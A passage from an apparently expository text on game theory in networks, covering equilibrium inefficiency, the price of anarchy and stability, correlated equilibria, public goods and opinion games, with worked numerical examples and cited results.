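When players have identical interests, they all receive the same payoff, so an action that is best for one player, given what the others do, is best for all of them. Every entry of D is therefore zero at an interior equilibrium. Such an equilibrium passes both tests but may still be a poor one, as the next example shows.

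These exceptions depend on exact equalities between payoffs, so small changes usually destroy them. Efficient corner solutions can survive small changes, because a player at zero can't do less, and equilibrium requires only that their own marginal payoff is zero or negative. Suppose my first unit of help would lower my payoff by 3 and raise my neighbours' total payoff by 2. I don't help, and a planner wouldn't want me to. This remains true if their gain rises to 2.1. If it rises to 4, helping would raise the total payoff, but I still don't help. The prisoner's dilemma has this last structure, since working lowers a friend's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2.

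### Two causes of loss

Suppose two colleagues each choose between programs A and B. Each gets 2 if both choose A, 1 if both choose B, and 0 if they choose differently. Their interests are identical, so neither ignores an effect on the other. Yet both choosing B is an equilibrium, because a colleague who switches alone gets 0 instead of 1.

The marginal tests can't detect this problem. If either colleague starts choosing A with a small probability, both expect less than 1. They can reach the better outcome only if both make a large change. In another equilibrium, each chooses A with probability 1/3. Every marginal effect is zero there, so it passes both tests, but each colleague expects only 2/3. This equilibrium is a saddle point, and both would gain if both chose A slightly more often.

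So an equilibrium can fall short of the social optimum for two reasons. Players may ignore their effects on others, as in the star, which has only one equilibrium, or they may fail to coordinate on a better equilibrium, as the colleagues do. Nehzati (2026) proves in *No Welfare Ties Between Pure-Strategy Nash Equilibria* that different equilibria typically have different total payoffs when payoffs are smooth and strategy sets have no boundary points.

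Some games have both problems. Rudov and colleagues use a version of an example by the game theorist Robert Aumann, in which we can think of each player as either pressing a claim or giving way:

| | Second presses | Second gives way |
|---|---|---|
| **First presses** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **First gives way** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

In one equilibrium, each player tosses a coin to decide whether to press or give way, and their expected payoffs add up to 4. In each of the other two, one player presses and the other gives way, for a total of 5. A mediator can do better by picking one of the three outcomes other than 0, 0 with equal probability and privately telling each player what to do. A player told to press knows the other will give way, so they get 4 by obeying and would get 3 by disobeying. A player told to give way knows the other is equally likely to press or give way, and expects 2 whether they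 obey or not. Neither player gains by disobeying, so this is a correlated equilibrium, and its expected total is 5.33.

No correlated equilibrium has a higher total. To reach 6, both players would have to give way every time, and each would then prefer to press. Advice can solve the coordination problem, but the rest of the loss remains as long as players ignore how much pressing reduces the other's payoff.

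Rudov and colleagues prove that a mediator can generically raise total payoff whenever three or more players randomise. When everyone has two actions and randomises, part of the reason is that n players use all 2ⁿ combinations of actions (8 for three players), while a correlated equilibrium that uniquely maximises some objective uses at most 2n + 1 (7 for three players). But when payoffs are suitably concave, as in the star, the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium, so a mediator's advice can't help. To raise total payoff, the players then need different incentives or a binding agreement.

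### When helping others is costly

Agreements are especially important when each player's effort costs them more than it returns to them, and only others benefit. Elliott and Golub (2019), in *A Network Approach to Public Goods*, study this case, with negotiations over pollution as one example. They assume that payoffs are concave, that more effort always costs the player who makes it, and that it never hurts anyone else. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to do nothing. (We can also interpret x_i as effort beyond what a player would make for their own benefit.)

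To find out whether an agreement could help everyone, they define a benefits matrix B. Its diagonal entries are zero, and its other entries are

B_ij = (∂u_i/∂x_j) / (−∂u_i/∂x_i).

The numerator is what i gains from a little more effort by j, and the denominator is what i loses from a little more effort of its own. B_ij is therefore how much extra effort i would be willing to make in return for one extra unit from j.

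Elliott and Golub prove that actions where everyone makes some effort are Pareto efficient exactly when the spectral radius of B, ρ(B), equals 1. The result assumes that the players can't be split into two groups, one of which gains nothing from the other's effort. Doing nothing is Pareto efficient exactly when ρ(B) is at most 1.

The proof uses a vector d of positive numbers for which Bd = ρd. If each player i increases their effort by a small amount proportional to d_i, the others' extra effort raises i's payoff by ρ times as much as i's own extra effort lowers it. Everyone therefore gains from the increase if ρ is above 1, and from a decrease in the same proportions if ρ is below 1. If ρ equals 1, there are positive weights θ with θᵀB = θᵀ, and the actions maximise the sum of payoffs weighted by θ.

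For two players, the spectral radius is the square root of B₁₂ × B₂₁, so the test is whether that product equals 1. Suppose two towns can each reduce pollution, and town 1 benefits more from the other's reductions:

u₁ = 6 ln(1 + x₂) − x₁

u₂ = 1.5 ln(1 + x₁) − x₂

Here B₁₂ = 6/(1 + x₂) and B₂₁ = 1.5/(1 + x₁), so positive reductions are Pareto efficient when (1 + x₁)(1 + x₂) = 9.

| Reductions (x₁, x₂) | B₁₂, B₂₁ | ρ(B) | Payoffs | Total |
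|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0, 0** | 6, 1.5 | 3 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| **3.5, 1** | 3, 0.33 | 1 | 0.66, 1.26 | 1.92 |
| **0.5, 5** | 1, 1 | 1 | 10.25, −4.39 | 5.86 |
| **5, 5** | 1, 0.25 | 0.5 | 5.75, −2.31 | 3.44 |

When neither town cuts anything, ρ is 3. The vector d has d₁ = 2d₂, so town 1 should cut twice as much as town 2. If town 1 cuts 0.2 and town 2 cuts 0.1, town 1 gains 0.37 and town 2 gains 0.17. At (5, 5), both towns would gain by cutting less.

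Both middle rows are Pareto efficient, but only (0.5, 5) maximises total payoff. Each town's marginal cost is 1, so the total is highest when each column of B adds up to 1. Town 2 loses 4.39 at (0.5, 5) and would agree to it only if town 1 compensated it. At (3.5, 1) both towns gain without payments, but the total is much lower. A planner would choose those reductions if town 2's payoff counted three times as much as town 1's.

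Doubling a town's payoff doubles the numerator and the denominator of its entries in B, so the Pareto test doesn't depend on the units of payoff. The test for total payoff does. As a check on the star, we can compute B at the planner's efforts of 4, 3 and 3. The centre's entries are 0.667 for each leaf, each leaf's entry for the centre is 0.75, and the spectral radius is exactly 1. (The star's payoffs aren't concave, so this confirms only that the optimum passes the test.)

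In larger networks, the spectral radius ρ depends on cycles, through which help eventually returns to the player who gave it. If the only links form a single cycle, ρ is the geometric mean of their strengths. If there are no cycles, ρ is zero, and no agreement to exchange effort can help everyone, however much the players who receive help would benefit.

So a player who gives little can still be essential. In a four-player example from Elliott and Golub, every cycle passes through player 4, who provides the smallest marginal benefits. If player 4 leaves the negotiations, the other three cannot make an agreement that helps them all, but they can still make one with player 4 if any one of them leaves instead.

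Elliott and Golub also consider players who benefit from some of their own effort. They prove that a Nash equilibrium can then be Pareto efficient only if no one makes any effort. As in the star, a little more effort by an active player would barely lower that player's own payoff and would help others.

### Markets with a different network for each good

In a market, externalities don't always cause inefficiency. In *When Do Markets Work?*, Li, Zenou and Zhou (2026) study people who trade fixed amounts of several goods at market prices. Each good has its own network of externalities, and together these form a multiplex network. For instance, neighbours might enjoy someone's garden, while only colleagues notice their clothes.

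One example has two consumers and two goods, x and y, with two units of each good. Consumer 1 benefits 70% as much from consumer 2's consumption of y as from their own. Suppose each consumer starts with one unit of each good and gives the goods equal weight. In the market equilibrium, consumer 1 has 1.149 of x and 0.788 of y, while consumer 2 has 0.851 of x and 1.212 of y.

This outcome is inefficient. If consumer 1 gave consumer 2 0.1 of y in exchange for 0.04 of x, both would be better off, because consumer 1 would still enjoy 70% of the y they gave away. But when trading at market prices, consumer 1 treats consumer 2's consumption as fixed, so they wouldn't sell 0.1 of y for less than about 0.07 of x.

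The equilibrium becomes efficient if consumer 2 also benefits from consumer 1's y in the same way. Each consumer's y then benefits the other equally, so the externality gives no reason to move y between them. The equilibrium also becomes efficient if still only consumer 1 benefits from the other's consumption, but benefits equally from consumer 2's x and y. Both goods then do more good when consumer 2 consumes them, by the same proportion, so the consumers gain nothing by exchanging one for the other.

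Li and colleagues prove a general condition. For each good, compute a centrality for every consumer i from

c_i = 1 − φ Σ_j g_ji c_j,

where φ and g_ji refer to that good's network. A market equilibrium where everyone consumes some of each good is Pareto efficient exactly when the lists of centralities for all goods are proportional to one another. In the first example they are (1, 1) for x and (1, 0.3) for y, which aren't proportional. When the externality applies to both goods, both lists are (1, 0.3).

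The condition holds if, for each good, the total weight of the links through which a person's consumption affects others is the same for everyone. It also holds if all goods have the same network and the same φ. When it fails, Li and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, which is closely related to Gordan's theorem, to construct an exchange that makes everyone better off.

The result relies on people taking prices as given. *Inefficiency of smooth market mechanisms* shows that Nash equilibria tend to be inefficient for generic preferences when a finite number of traders can influence the market through their own strategies. Even with given prices, Li and colleagues treat their condition as a benchmark that real networks will rarely meet exactly, but an equilibrium that misses it can still be close to efficient. In an example with three consumers and three goods, one good had no externalities, one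 had a star network and one had a network linking everybody. The market equilibrium was inefficient, but giving each consumer the utility they had at equilibrium would still have taken 97.5% of the goods.

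## Computing the loss in the linear-quadratic game

We can use the tests in the previous section to find out whether an equilibrium falls short of the social optimum, but not by how much. In the linear-quadratic game, we can compute the shortfall exactly, because the equilibrium and the optimum both solve linear equations.

### The planner's solution

Adding up the players' payoffs gives

V = Σ_i b_i x_i − ½ Σ_i x_i² + φ Σ_i Σ_j g_ij x_i x_j.

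To find the optimum, differentiate V with respect to each x_i and set the result to zero:

x_i = b_i + φ Σ_j g_ij x_j + φ Σ_j g_ji x_j.

If links are symmetric, so that g_ij = g_ji, the two sums are equal and we are back at the best-response rule with the link strength doubled, x = b + 2φGx. Its solution is

x = (I − 2φG)^(-1) b.

The factor of 2 arises because each link benefits two people, so the product x_i x_j appears in V once for i and once for j. Jackson and Zenou point out that the equilibrium instead maximises V with the double sum cut in half. This is a potential function, meaning that when one player changes their action, the function changes by exactly as much as that player's own payoff. Selfish players therefore act as if they were maximising a total that counts each link's benefit only once.

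With complements, equilibrium effort is too low. The optimum is the sum b + 2φGb + 4φ²G²b + …, which counts the same walks as the equilibrium but gives a walk of length k a weight 2^k times as large. For the centre of the star with φ = 0.25, the terms are 1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 + …, so optimal effort is 4, compared with 1.714 at equilibrium.

The sum converges only if 2φ times the largest eigenvalue of G is below 1. Under this condition V is concave, although the individual payoffs are not, so the solution maximizes V. For the star, the condition is φ < 0.354, half the limit for the equilibrium. Since φ = 0.25 satisfies this, the efforts of 4, 3 and 3 found earlier are optimal, and their total payoff of 5 is 1.424 times the equilibrium total.

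### A formula that holds only at equilibrium

There is a shortcut for each of these totals, and it is easy to mix them up. At equilibrium, as we saw, player i's payoff is ½x_i². At the optimum, x_i = b_i + 2φ Σ_j g_ij x_j, so the network term φ Σ_j g_ij x_j equals ½(x_i − b_i). Substituting this into the payoff gives

u_i = b_i x_i − ½x_i² + ½x_i(x_i − b_i) = ½b_i x_i.

Total payoff is therefore ½ Σ_i x_i² at equilibrium and ½ Σ_i b_i x_i at the optimum. In the star, the optimal total is ½(4 + 3 + 3) = 5.

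The 2012 working paper by Jackson and Zenou miscalculates the total payoff at the optimum. Its equation 12 applies the equilibrium formula "analogously", which for the star gives ½(16 + 9 + 9) = 17. That is the total cost of effort at the optimum. Standalone returns contribute 10 and links contribute 12, so the total payoff is 10 + 12 − 17 = 5. The wrong formula would make the total payoff at the optimum appear 4.8 times as large as at the equilibrium. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's formula for the optimal efforts, or its result that a suitable subsidy leads players to choose them.

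### Splitting the loss into components

So far we have computed the loss for one network and one list of standalone returns. Golub finds the largest possible ratio for any symmetric network, using the eigenvectors of φG. An eigenvector is a list of numbers that are all scaled by the same factor μ, the eigenvalue, when we multiply the list by the matrix.

Suppose the standalone returns b happen to be an eigenvector of φG with eigenvalue μ. Everyone's effort is then a multiple of their own return:

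- At equilibrium, x = b/(1 − μ), and total payoff is ½ Σ_i b_i² / (1 − μ)².
- At the optimum, x = b/(1 − 2μ), and total payoff is ½ Σ_i b_i² / (1 − 2μ).

Dividing the optimal total by the equilibrium total gives

(1 − μ)² / (1 − 2μ) = 1 + μ² / (1 − 2μ).

A symmetric matrix for n players has n eigenvectors at right angles to one another. We can write any list of returns b as a sum of multiples of them, though most lists aren't eigenvectors themselves. Because the eigenvectors are at right angles, the products of different components sum to zero across players, so total payoff is the sum of what each component would produce alone.

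For the star with b = 1 for everyone, the contributions are:

| Eigenvector (centre, A, B) | μ | Payoff at equilibrium | Payoff at optimum | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **(1.414, 1, 1)** | 0.354 | 3.487 | 4.975 | 1.427 |
| **(0, 1, −1)** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **(−1.414, 1, 1)** | −0.354 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 1.073 |
| **Total** | | 3.510 | 5 | 1.424 |

The overall ratio is an average of the ratios for the components, weighted by what each contributes at equilibrium. It can't be higher than the highest of them. The formula 1 + μ²/(1 − 2μ) rises with μ when μ is positive, and a negative eigenvalue gives a lower ratio than a positive one of the same size. If no link is negative, the largest eigenvalue is also the largest in absolute value, which is the spectral radius ρ. So the highest possible ratio is

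(1 − ρ)² / (1 − 2ρ).

Golub calls this the price of anarchy. The term generally means the ratio of total payoff at the social optimum to total payoff at the worst equilibrium. This game has only one equilibrium, so Golub fixes the network and takes the worst case over all positive b instead. For the star, ρ is 0.354 and the price of anarchy is 1.427.

The worst case occurs when standalone returns are proportional to the leading eigenvector, the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue. Its entries are all positive in a connected network, so such returns are possible. In the star, the centre's return would have to be 1.414 times each leaf's, and total payoff would be 4.786 at equilibrium and 6.828 at the optimum. The players with the highest returns would then also be the ones whose effort benefits others most. Equal returns are close to this pattern. With them, 99% of the star's equilibrium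 payoff comes from the leading component, so its ratio of 1.424 is close to the maximum.

We can also use the formulas to find out where nothing is lost. For a component with eigenvalue μ and squared length β², the optimal total exceeds the equilibrium total by

½β² μ² / ((1 − 2μ)(1 − μ)²).

If a component is present in b, its loss is zero only when μ = 0. In the star, the eigenvector (0, 1, −1) has μ = 0. It represents a difference between the leaves, which doesn't affect the centre because the centre responds only to their sum. If A's return is 1.5 and B's is 0.5, instead of 1 each, total payoff rises by 0.25 both at equilibrium and at the optimum, so the loss is still 1.490.

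This can't remove the loss altogether if all returns are positive, because b then has a component along the leading eigenvector, whose eigenvalue is positive in any network with a link.

### How the loss grows as feedback gets stronger

When links are weak, the loss is small. The price of anarchy exceeds 1 by about ρ², so halving a small φ cuts the proportional loss to about a quarter. Effort is then only slightly too low, and each missing unit is worth only slightly more than it costs. As ρ approaches ½, the loss grows without limit:

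| ρ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Price of anarchy** | 1.01 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 1.80 | 3.03 | 13.0 |

Equilibrium efforts stay finite near ρ = ½. If returns are proportional to the leading eigenvector, each player chooses about twice their standalone effort, and total payoff is about four times what it would be without links. But the planner's efforts grow without bound as ρ rises toward ½, because when everyone works harder in the right proportions, the benefits from links grow almost as fast as the costs of effort. For ρ between ½ and 1, there is still an equilibrium, but total payoff has no maximum.

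In the star, this happens quickly. At φ = 0.35, the planner would choose 120 for the centre and 85 for each leaf, which are the efforts the players would choose on their own at φ = 0.7. Total payoff would be 145, compared with 5.73 at the equilibrium for φ = 0.35.

We shouldn't take such numbers literally. They depend on the assumption that a player can work 120 times as hard as they would alone, with the same formulas for costs and benefits. If nobody can exert more than 10 units of effort, the planner's best choice is 10 for the centre and 8 for each leaf. Total payoff is then 24, and the ratio falls from 25 to 4.2. A very large price of anarchy in this model is a sign that the modeller needs to include limits on effort.

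The price of anarchy depends on the shape of the network as well as the strength of its links. Suppose ten players have links of strength 0.05. In a ring, ρ is 0.1 and the price of anarchy is 1.01. In a star, which has one link fewer, ρ is 0.15 and the price of anarchy is 1.03. If every player is linked to every other, ρ is 0.45 and the price of anarchy is 3.03.

A ratio of payoffs is meaningful only if a payoff of zero has a meaning. Here zero is what players get if nobody does anything. If each player in our star received an extra 10 from some unrelated source, the loss would still be 1.490, but the ratio would fall from 1.424 to 1.044.

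### Substitutes

If φ is negative, actions are substitutes and externalities are negative. With two linked players, b = 1 and φ = −0.25, each player's best response is 1 minus 0.25 times the other's action, so both choose 0.8 at equilibrium. The planner doubles the network term, which gives x = 1 − 0.5x, or 0.667 each. The equilibrium actions are too high because each player ignores the harm to the other. Total payoff is 0.64 at equilibrium and 0.667 at the optimum, which is 1.042 times as high.

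If the two players are firms that sell similar products, the planner is a cartel that restricts output to raise profits. The firms' customers aren't players, so V leaves out what they lose from the restriction, and calling the outcome a social optimum would be misleading.

Unequal returns can raise the loss. If the second player's return is 0.5, the players choose 0.933 and 0.267 in equilibrium, while the planner would have them choose 1 and 0. The ratio is then 1.061. Golub's formula assumes complements, and with substitutes it gives only an upper limit on the ratio, here 1.125. The ratio reaches that limit only if b is proportional to (1, −1), which requires one player to have a negative return.

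In larger networks, some players can do too little at equilibrium even when externalities are negative. In the three-player star with φ = −0.25, the centre chooses 0.571 and each leaf 0.857 at equilibrium, but total payoff is highest when the centre chooses 0 and each leaf 1. The centre's action lowers the payoffs of both leaves, so it should stop, and the leaves should then do more.

This example is also at the limit of where the formula works. At φ = −0.3, the planner's formula gives −0.714 for the centre, which isn't a permitted action. The true optimum is still 0 for the centre and 1 for each leaf, with a total of 1. The formula's total of 1.071 would overstate the loss. All the results based on matrix inverses require interior solutions, so anyone using them with substitutes should check that no action is negative.

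### When links are not symmetric

Golub's formula also requires equal cost coefficients and symmetric links. Rescaling payoffs can make the coefficients equal, but it changes what total payoff measures. If the links aren't symmetric, the formula can miss nearly all of the loss.

Suppose a software developer makes tools that help 15 users, and nothing the users do affects the developer. Let b = 1 for everyone, and let each user benefit from the developer's effort with φ = 0.25. This network has no cycles, so ρ = 0 and the formula would give a price of anarchy of 1. At equilibrium, the developer chooses 1 and each user chooses 1.25, for a total payoff of 12.2. The planner would choose 76 for the developer and 20 for each user, for a total payoff of 188. The true price of anarchy is therefore 15.4. With one more user, total payoff would have no maximum.

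The formula fails when G is asymmetric because the planner's condition involves φ(G + Gᵀ), where Gᵀ is G with every link reversed. A benefit that flows only one way produces no feedback among selfish players, but the planner counts it when choosing both players' actions. For any asymmetric network, we can still solve the equilibrium and planner's equations and compare total payoffs, but we can no longer express the worst case through the spectral radius of φG alone.

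Rokade, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric Network Games*, apply the potential function of the symmetric game to asymmetric networks, where it tracks each player's payoff changes only approximately. They prove that the actions that maximise it are an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by deviating. Their formula for ε is proportional to the largest mismatch Σ_j |g_ij − g_ji| of any player. They think of these actions as what a central planner might recommend.

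For example, suppose player 1 benefits from player 2's effort with φ = 0.25, player 2 does not benefit from player 1's, and both have b = 1. In the exact equilibrium, player 1 chooses 1.25 and player 2 chooses 1, which gives a total payoff of 1.281. The potential function is highest when both choose 1.143. The total payoff is then 1.306, and either player could gain only 0.010 by deviating. At the optimum, both choose 1.333, and the total payoff is also 1.333.

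The bounds hold under fairly strict assumptions. In a network of n players, every link must be weaker than 1/(2n) in absolute value, after multiplying by φ. The standalone returns must also be small enough, relative to the range of permitted actions, to keep solutions interior. The optimal total is then at most the following multiple of the total at the recommended actions:

- (1 − λ_min)(1 − ½λ_min)² / (1 − λ_max)², where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of φ(G + Gᵀ).
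- (1 + s)³ / (1 − s)², where s is the largest total strength of any one player's incoming and outgoing links, multiplied by |φ|.
- (1 + t)³ / (1 − t)², where t is 2n times the strength of the strongest link, again including φ.

Each bound needs less information than the one before it and is weaker. If the network is symmetric, the recommended actions are the exact equilibrium and the bounds apply to the price of anarchy itself, so we can check how tight they are. Our star's φ = 0.25 exceeds the limit on link strength, which is 0.167 for three players, so we use φ = 0.125 instead. The bounds are then 4.5, 13.5 and 86, while the price of anarchy from Golub's formula is 1.05.

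We can do better because total payoff depends only on the average of g_ij and g_ji. If we replace both with their average, V stays the same for every list of actions, and the recommended actions become the equilibrium of the new, symmetric game. So when links are non-negative, Golub's formula gives a sharp bound for the recommended actions, with ρ computed from the averaged network. But neither this argument nor the bounds by Rokade and colleagues cover the exact equilibrium of an asymmetric game, such as the developer example, where the users would choose 1.25 and the developer 1.

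### A network game whose loss stays small

The eigenvector method comes from a game about opinions, in which the loss has a low ceiling. Bindel, Kleinberg and Oren (2012), in *How Bad is Forming Your Own Opinion?*, give each person i a fixed private opinion s_i and let them choose an opinion z_i to express. Person i's cost is

(z_i − s_i)² + Σ_j w_ij (z_i − z_j)²,

where w_ij is the weight of the link to j. People dislike departing from what they believe, and they dislike disagreeing with their neighbours. The best response is a weighted average of a person's private opinion and the opinions their neighbours express.

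Suppose three people in a line have private opinions 0, 1/2 and 1, and each link has weight 1. The middle person stays at 1/2. At equilibrium, the outer two express 1/4 and 3/4, and the total cost is 3/8. A planner would move them to 1/3 and 2/3, which lowers the total cost to 1/3. The outer two compromise too little at equilibrium because each ignores that moving closer to the middle person would also lower that person's cost.

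The ratio of these costs is 9/8, and Bindel and colleagues prove that no undirected network has a higher ratio, whatever the private opinions. The result still holds if people attach different weights to their private opinions, or if some people never change what they express.

The proof splits the private opinions into components, as we did with standalone returns. The relevant matrix is the Laplacian L, which has each person's total link weight on the diagonal and −w_ij elsewhere. The equilibrium is z = (I + L)^(-1) s. The optimum is z = (I + 2L)^(-1) s, so the planner again doubles the network term. For a component whose eigenvalue of L is ℓ, the ratio of equilibrium cost to optimal cost works out as

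1 + ℓ / (2(1 + ℓ)²).

It reaches its maximum of 9/8 at ℓ = 1. In the line of three, the private opinions form an eigenvector with this eigenvalue once ½ is subtracted from each, which doesn't affect disagreement. If ℓ is close to 0, people hardly care about their neighbours' opinions, so there is little externality to ignore. If ℓ is very large, people nearly agree both at equilibrium and at the optimum.

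In the effort game, strong links have the opposite effect. Each player adds φ times their neighbours' total effort to their own standalone level, so efforts can reinforce each other. In the opinion game, people average, so nobody expresses an opinion outside the range of private opinions. A stronger link increases the pull towards a neighbour, but it also increases the penalty for moving past them. In both games the equilibrium condition is linear and the planner doubles the network term, but the loss is unbounded in the effort game and at most 12.5% in the opinion game.

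The worst case is also low when penalties grow faster than the square of the disagreement. In *How Bad Is Forming Your Own Multidimensional Opinion?*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2025) let people hold opinions on several related topics and set the penalty for each disagreement to its size raised to a power above 1. With squares, the worst case is still 9/8. It falls to 1.093 for cubes and approaches 2/(e ln 2), or about 1.061, as the power grows. They also prove that no convex penalty can guarantee a lower figure than this limit across all networks. For powers just above 1, the worst case is close to 2.

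The ceiling depends on people paying attention to each other. In another example from Bindel and colleagues, n − 1 people with private opinion 0 all follow a celebrity whose opinion is 1 and who follows nobody. Each follower expresses ½ at a cost of ½, so the total cost is (n − 1)/2. If the celebrity expressed 0 instead, the followers would have no cost and the celebrity's cost would be 1. The ratio therefore grows with the number of followers, much as the loss from the developer's low effort grows with the number of users. If links have equal weight and everyone has as many followers as people they follow, the ratio is again limited, to at most one more than the largest number of people anyone follows.

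## Judging games with several equilibria: local public goods and coordination

The effort game and the opinion game each have a single equilibrium, so it was clear which outcome to compare with the social optimum. Many other network games have several equilibria, some much better than others. The measured inefficiency of such a game depends on which equilibrium we compare with the optimum.

The price of anarchy is the total payoff at the social optimum divided by the total payoff in the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead. For the two colleagues from earlier, who get 2 each if both choose program A and 1 each if both choose B, the price of anarchy is 2 and the price of stability is 1, if we leave out randomised choices.

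The price of anarchy is useful to someone who can't influence which equilibrium the players reach and wants to know how bad the outcome could be. Someone who can recommend an equilibrium but can't enforce anything else, such as an employer who sets a default program, should look at the price of stability, which measures the loss that remains even if everyone agrees on the best equilibrium. Dividing the price of anarchy by the price of stability shows how much better the best equilibrium is than the worst.

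### A public good shared with neighbours

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, study a game in which each player's effort also benefits their neighbours. Farmers who try out a new crop are an example, since the farmers next door can learn from the results for free. Player i's payoff is

u_i = b(x_i + Σ_j g_ij x_j) − c x_i.

A player's benefit b rises with the sum of their own effort and their neighbours' effort, but more and more slowly. Each unit of effort costs c, and only the player who makes the effort bears that cost.

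Let x* be the amount at which one more unit is worth c, so that b′(x*) = c. Each player makes up the difference if their neighbours together provide less than x*, and otherwise provides nothing. The externality is positive and the actions are substitutes, as with vaccination.

We can find some of the equilibria from the network alone. A maximal independent set is a group of players with no links among them, such that everyone outside the group is linked to at least one member. If each member contributes x* and everyone else contributes nothing, the result is an equilibrium. No member has a neighbour who contributes, so x* is each member's best response. Everyone else already gets at least x* from neighbours, so they have no reason to contribute.

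Such a group always exists. We can build one by going through the players in any order and adding each one who has no link to anyone already added. Different orders can give different groups, and Bramoullé and Kranton note in their 2015 survey that the number of equilibria can grow exponentially with the number of players.

### A star with two equilibria

Take a star with one centre and three leaves, a benefit of 2√z from a total of z units, and a cost of 1 per unit. The marginal benefit is 1/√z, so x* = 1. The centre is a maximal independent set on its own, and so are the three leaves together. These give the only two equilibria:

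| | Effort (centre, each leaf) | Payoff (centre, each leaf) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Only the centre contributes** | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | 7 |
| **Only the leaves contribute** | 0, 1 | 3.46, 1 | 6.46 |
| **Social optimum** | 16, 0 | −8, 8 | 16 |

Each unit of effort from the centre benefits four people, so the planner increases the centre's effort until 4/√z = 1, which gives 16 units of effort and a total payoff of 16. The price of anarchy is 16/6.46, or 2.48, and the price of stability is 16/7, or 2.29.

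Moving from the better equilibrium to the optimum lowers the centre's payoff from 1 to −8 and raises each leaf's from 2 to 8. The centre would agree only if each leaf paid it at least 3 of the 6 that the leaf gains.

The two equilibria are inefficient for different reasons. When only the centre contributes, the effort comes from the player whose contribution benefits the most people, but the centre contributes 1 unit instead of 16. When only the leaves contribute, total effort is three times as high but total payoff is lower, because a unit from a leaf benefits only two people, compared with four for a unit from the centre.

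In the leaves' equilibrium, the centre's inactivity reduces total payoff more than the leaves' low effort does. If the centre provided the leaves' 3 units instead, total payoff would rise from 6.46 to 10.86. If the centre still did nothing but each leaf worked as hard as would be best for the group, total payoff would rise only to 7.46.

The equilibrium in which only the centre contributes has the higher total payoff for any benefit function of this kind. When the leaves contribute instead, the group provides two more units, and the only gain is that the centre benefits from three units instead of one. Each unit beyond the first is worth less to the centre than it costs to provide, so the gain is smaller than the extra cost.

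### Extra links can lower equilibrium payoffs

If the network has any links, no equilibrium of this game maximises total payoff, because some contributor always has a neighbour who would gain from a little more effort by that contributor. *Network Structure and Strategic Investments* (Rosenkranz and Weitzel, 2011) uses this result as part of the theory behind an experiment.

The size of the loss depends on the network. Four players can form six different connected networks, and the table shows total payoffs for all of them, with the same benefit and cost as before.

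| | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Optimum | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Line** | 6 | 6.83 | 11.66 | 1.94 | 1.71 |
| **Star** | 6.46 | 7 | 16 | 2.48 | 2.29 |
| **Triangle plus one player linked to a corner** | 6.83 | 7 | 16 | 2.34 | 2.29 |
| **Square** | 6.67 | 7.66 | 12 | 1.80 | 1.57 |
| **Square with one diagonal** | 7 | 7.66 | 16 | 2.29 | 2.09 |
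| **All linked** | 7 | 7 | 16 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

In the square's worst equilibrium, everyone contributes 1/3, so each player gets a total of only 1 unit. In the best, which looks less fair, two opposite corners contribute 1 each and the other two players get 2 units without contributing. Bramoullé and Kranton find more generally that having only a few players contribute can benefit the group if those players together have links to many others.

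Adding a diagonal between the two players who don't contribute leaves the best equilibrium unchanged but raises the optimum from 12 to 16, because there is now a player whose effort would benefit everyone. The price of stability therefore rises, although nobody is worse off. A high ratio can reflect unused opportunities in the network rather than low payoffs for selfish players.

Adding the second diagonal does cause harm, because it links the two contributors. Each can now rely on the other, so they no longer both contribute 1. Total effort falls from 2 to 1 in every equilibrium, and total payoff falls from 7.66 to 7. The planner gains nothing from this link either. A new link gives players access to more of the good but weakens their incentive to provide it, so Bramoullé and Kranton conclude that welfare can be higher when some links are missing.

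### The best equilibrium may not last

For an equilibrium to be a useful recommendation, players should return to it after small mistakes. Suppose the centre of the star contributes 0.99 instead of 1. Each leaf now contributes 0.01 to make up the difference. The centre gets 0.03 from the three leaves and cuts its contribution to 0.97. Each leaf then raises its contribution to 0.03, and the centre cuts back to 0.91. The centre's shortfall triples each time, until the centre contributes nothing and each leaf contributes 1.

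The equilibrium in which the leaves contribute is stable. If one leaf contributes a little less than 1, the centre still gets almost 3 units from the leaves and so contributes nothing, and the leaf goes back to 1. Rosenkranz and Weitzel give the general theorem, which is also due to Bramoullé and Kranton. An equilibrium is stable in this sense exactly when every player contributes either x* or nothing, and everyone who contributes nothing has at least two neighbours who contribute.

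So the star's price of stability refers to an unstable equilibrium. Despite its name, the ratio assumes only that no player can gain by changing alone. If we expect players to make small mistakes, the leaves' equilibrium is the more realistic one to judge, and its ratio of 2.48 is the more relevant figure. (Enough altruism would remove that equilibrium.)

The better equilibrium also depends on a neighbour's effort being a perfect substitute for one's own. Chadha and Kulkarni (2019), in *Aggregate Play and Welfare in Strategic Interaction on Networks*, study a version where each unit of a neighbour's effort counts as only δ units of one's own. They prove that in a star with n ≥ 3 leaves, the leaves' equilibrium is the only one if 1/n ≤ δ < 1.

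At δ = 0.99, the centre's 1 unit is worth only 0.99 to each leaf, which is enough to start the process above. The price of anarchy and the price of stability are then both 2.46. This 1% change in δ raises the price of stability from 2.29 to 2.46, although it hardly affects the value of any given list of efforts. Relying on the price of stability in this game would be risky without checking how exactly the assumptions must hold.

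When efforts are imperfect substitutes, there can also be only one way to share the work in equilibrium. If all four players are linked to one another and δ = 1, any division of 1 unit of effort among them is an equilibrium. If δ is below 1, the only equilibrium is for each player to contribute 1/(1 + 3δ), which is about 0.27 at δ = 0.9.

### Bounds on the best equilibrium

We can list every equilibrium when there are four players, but this quickly becomes impractical in large networks. *A Refined Study of the Complexity of Binary Networked Public Goods Games* (Yang and Wang, 2020) covers games in which each player either invests or doesn't, and the payoff depends on that choice and the number of neighbours who invest. It shows that finding an equilibrium and finding the choices with the highest total payoff are both NP-hard in general, which means that no known method is fast on all large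 cases. Both problems become tractable in some special networks, including those that resemble trees closely enough.

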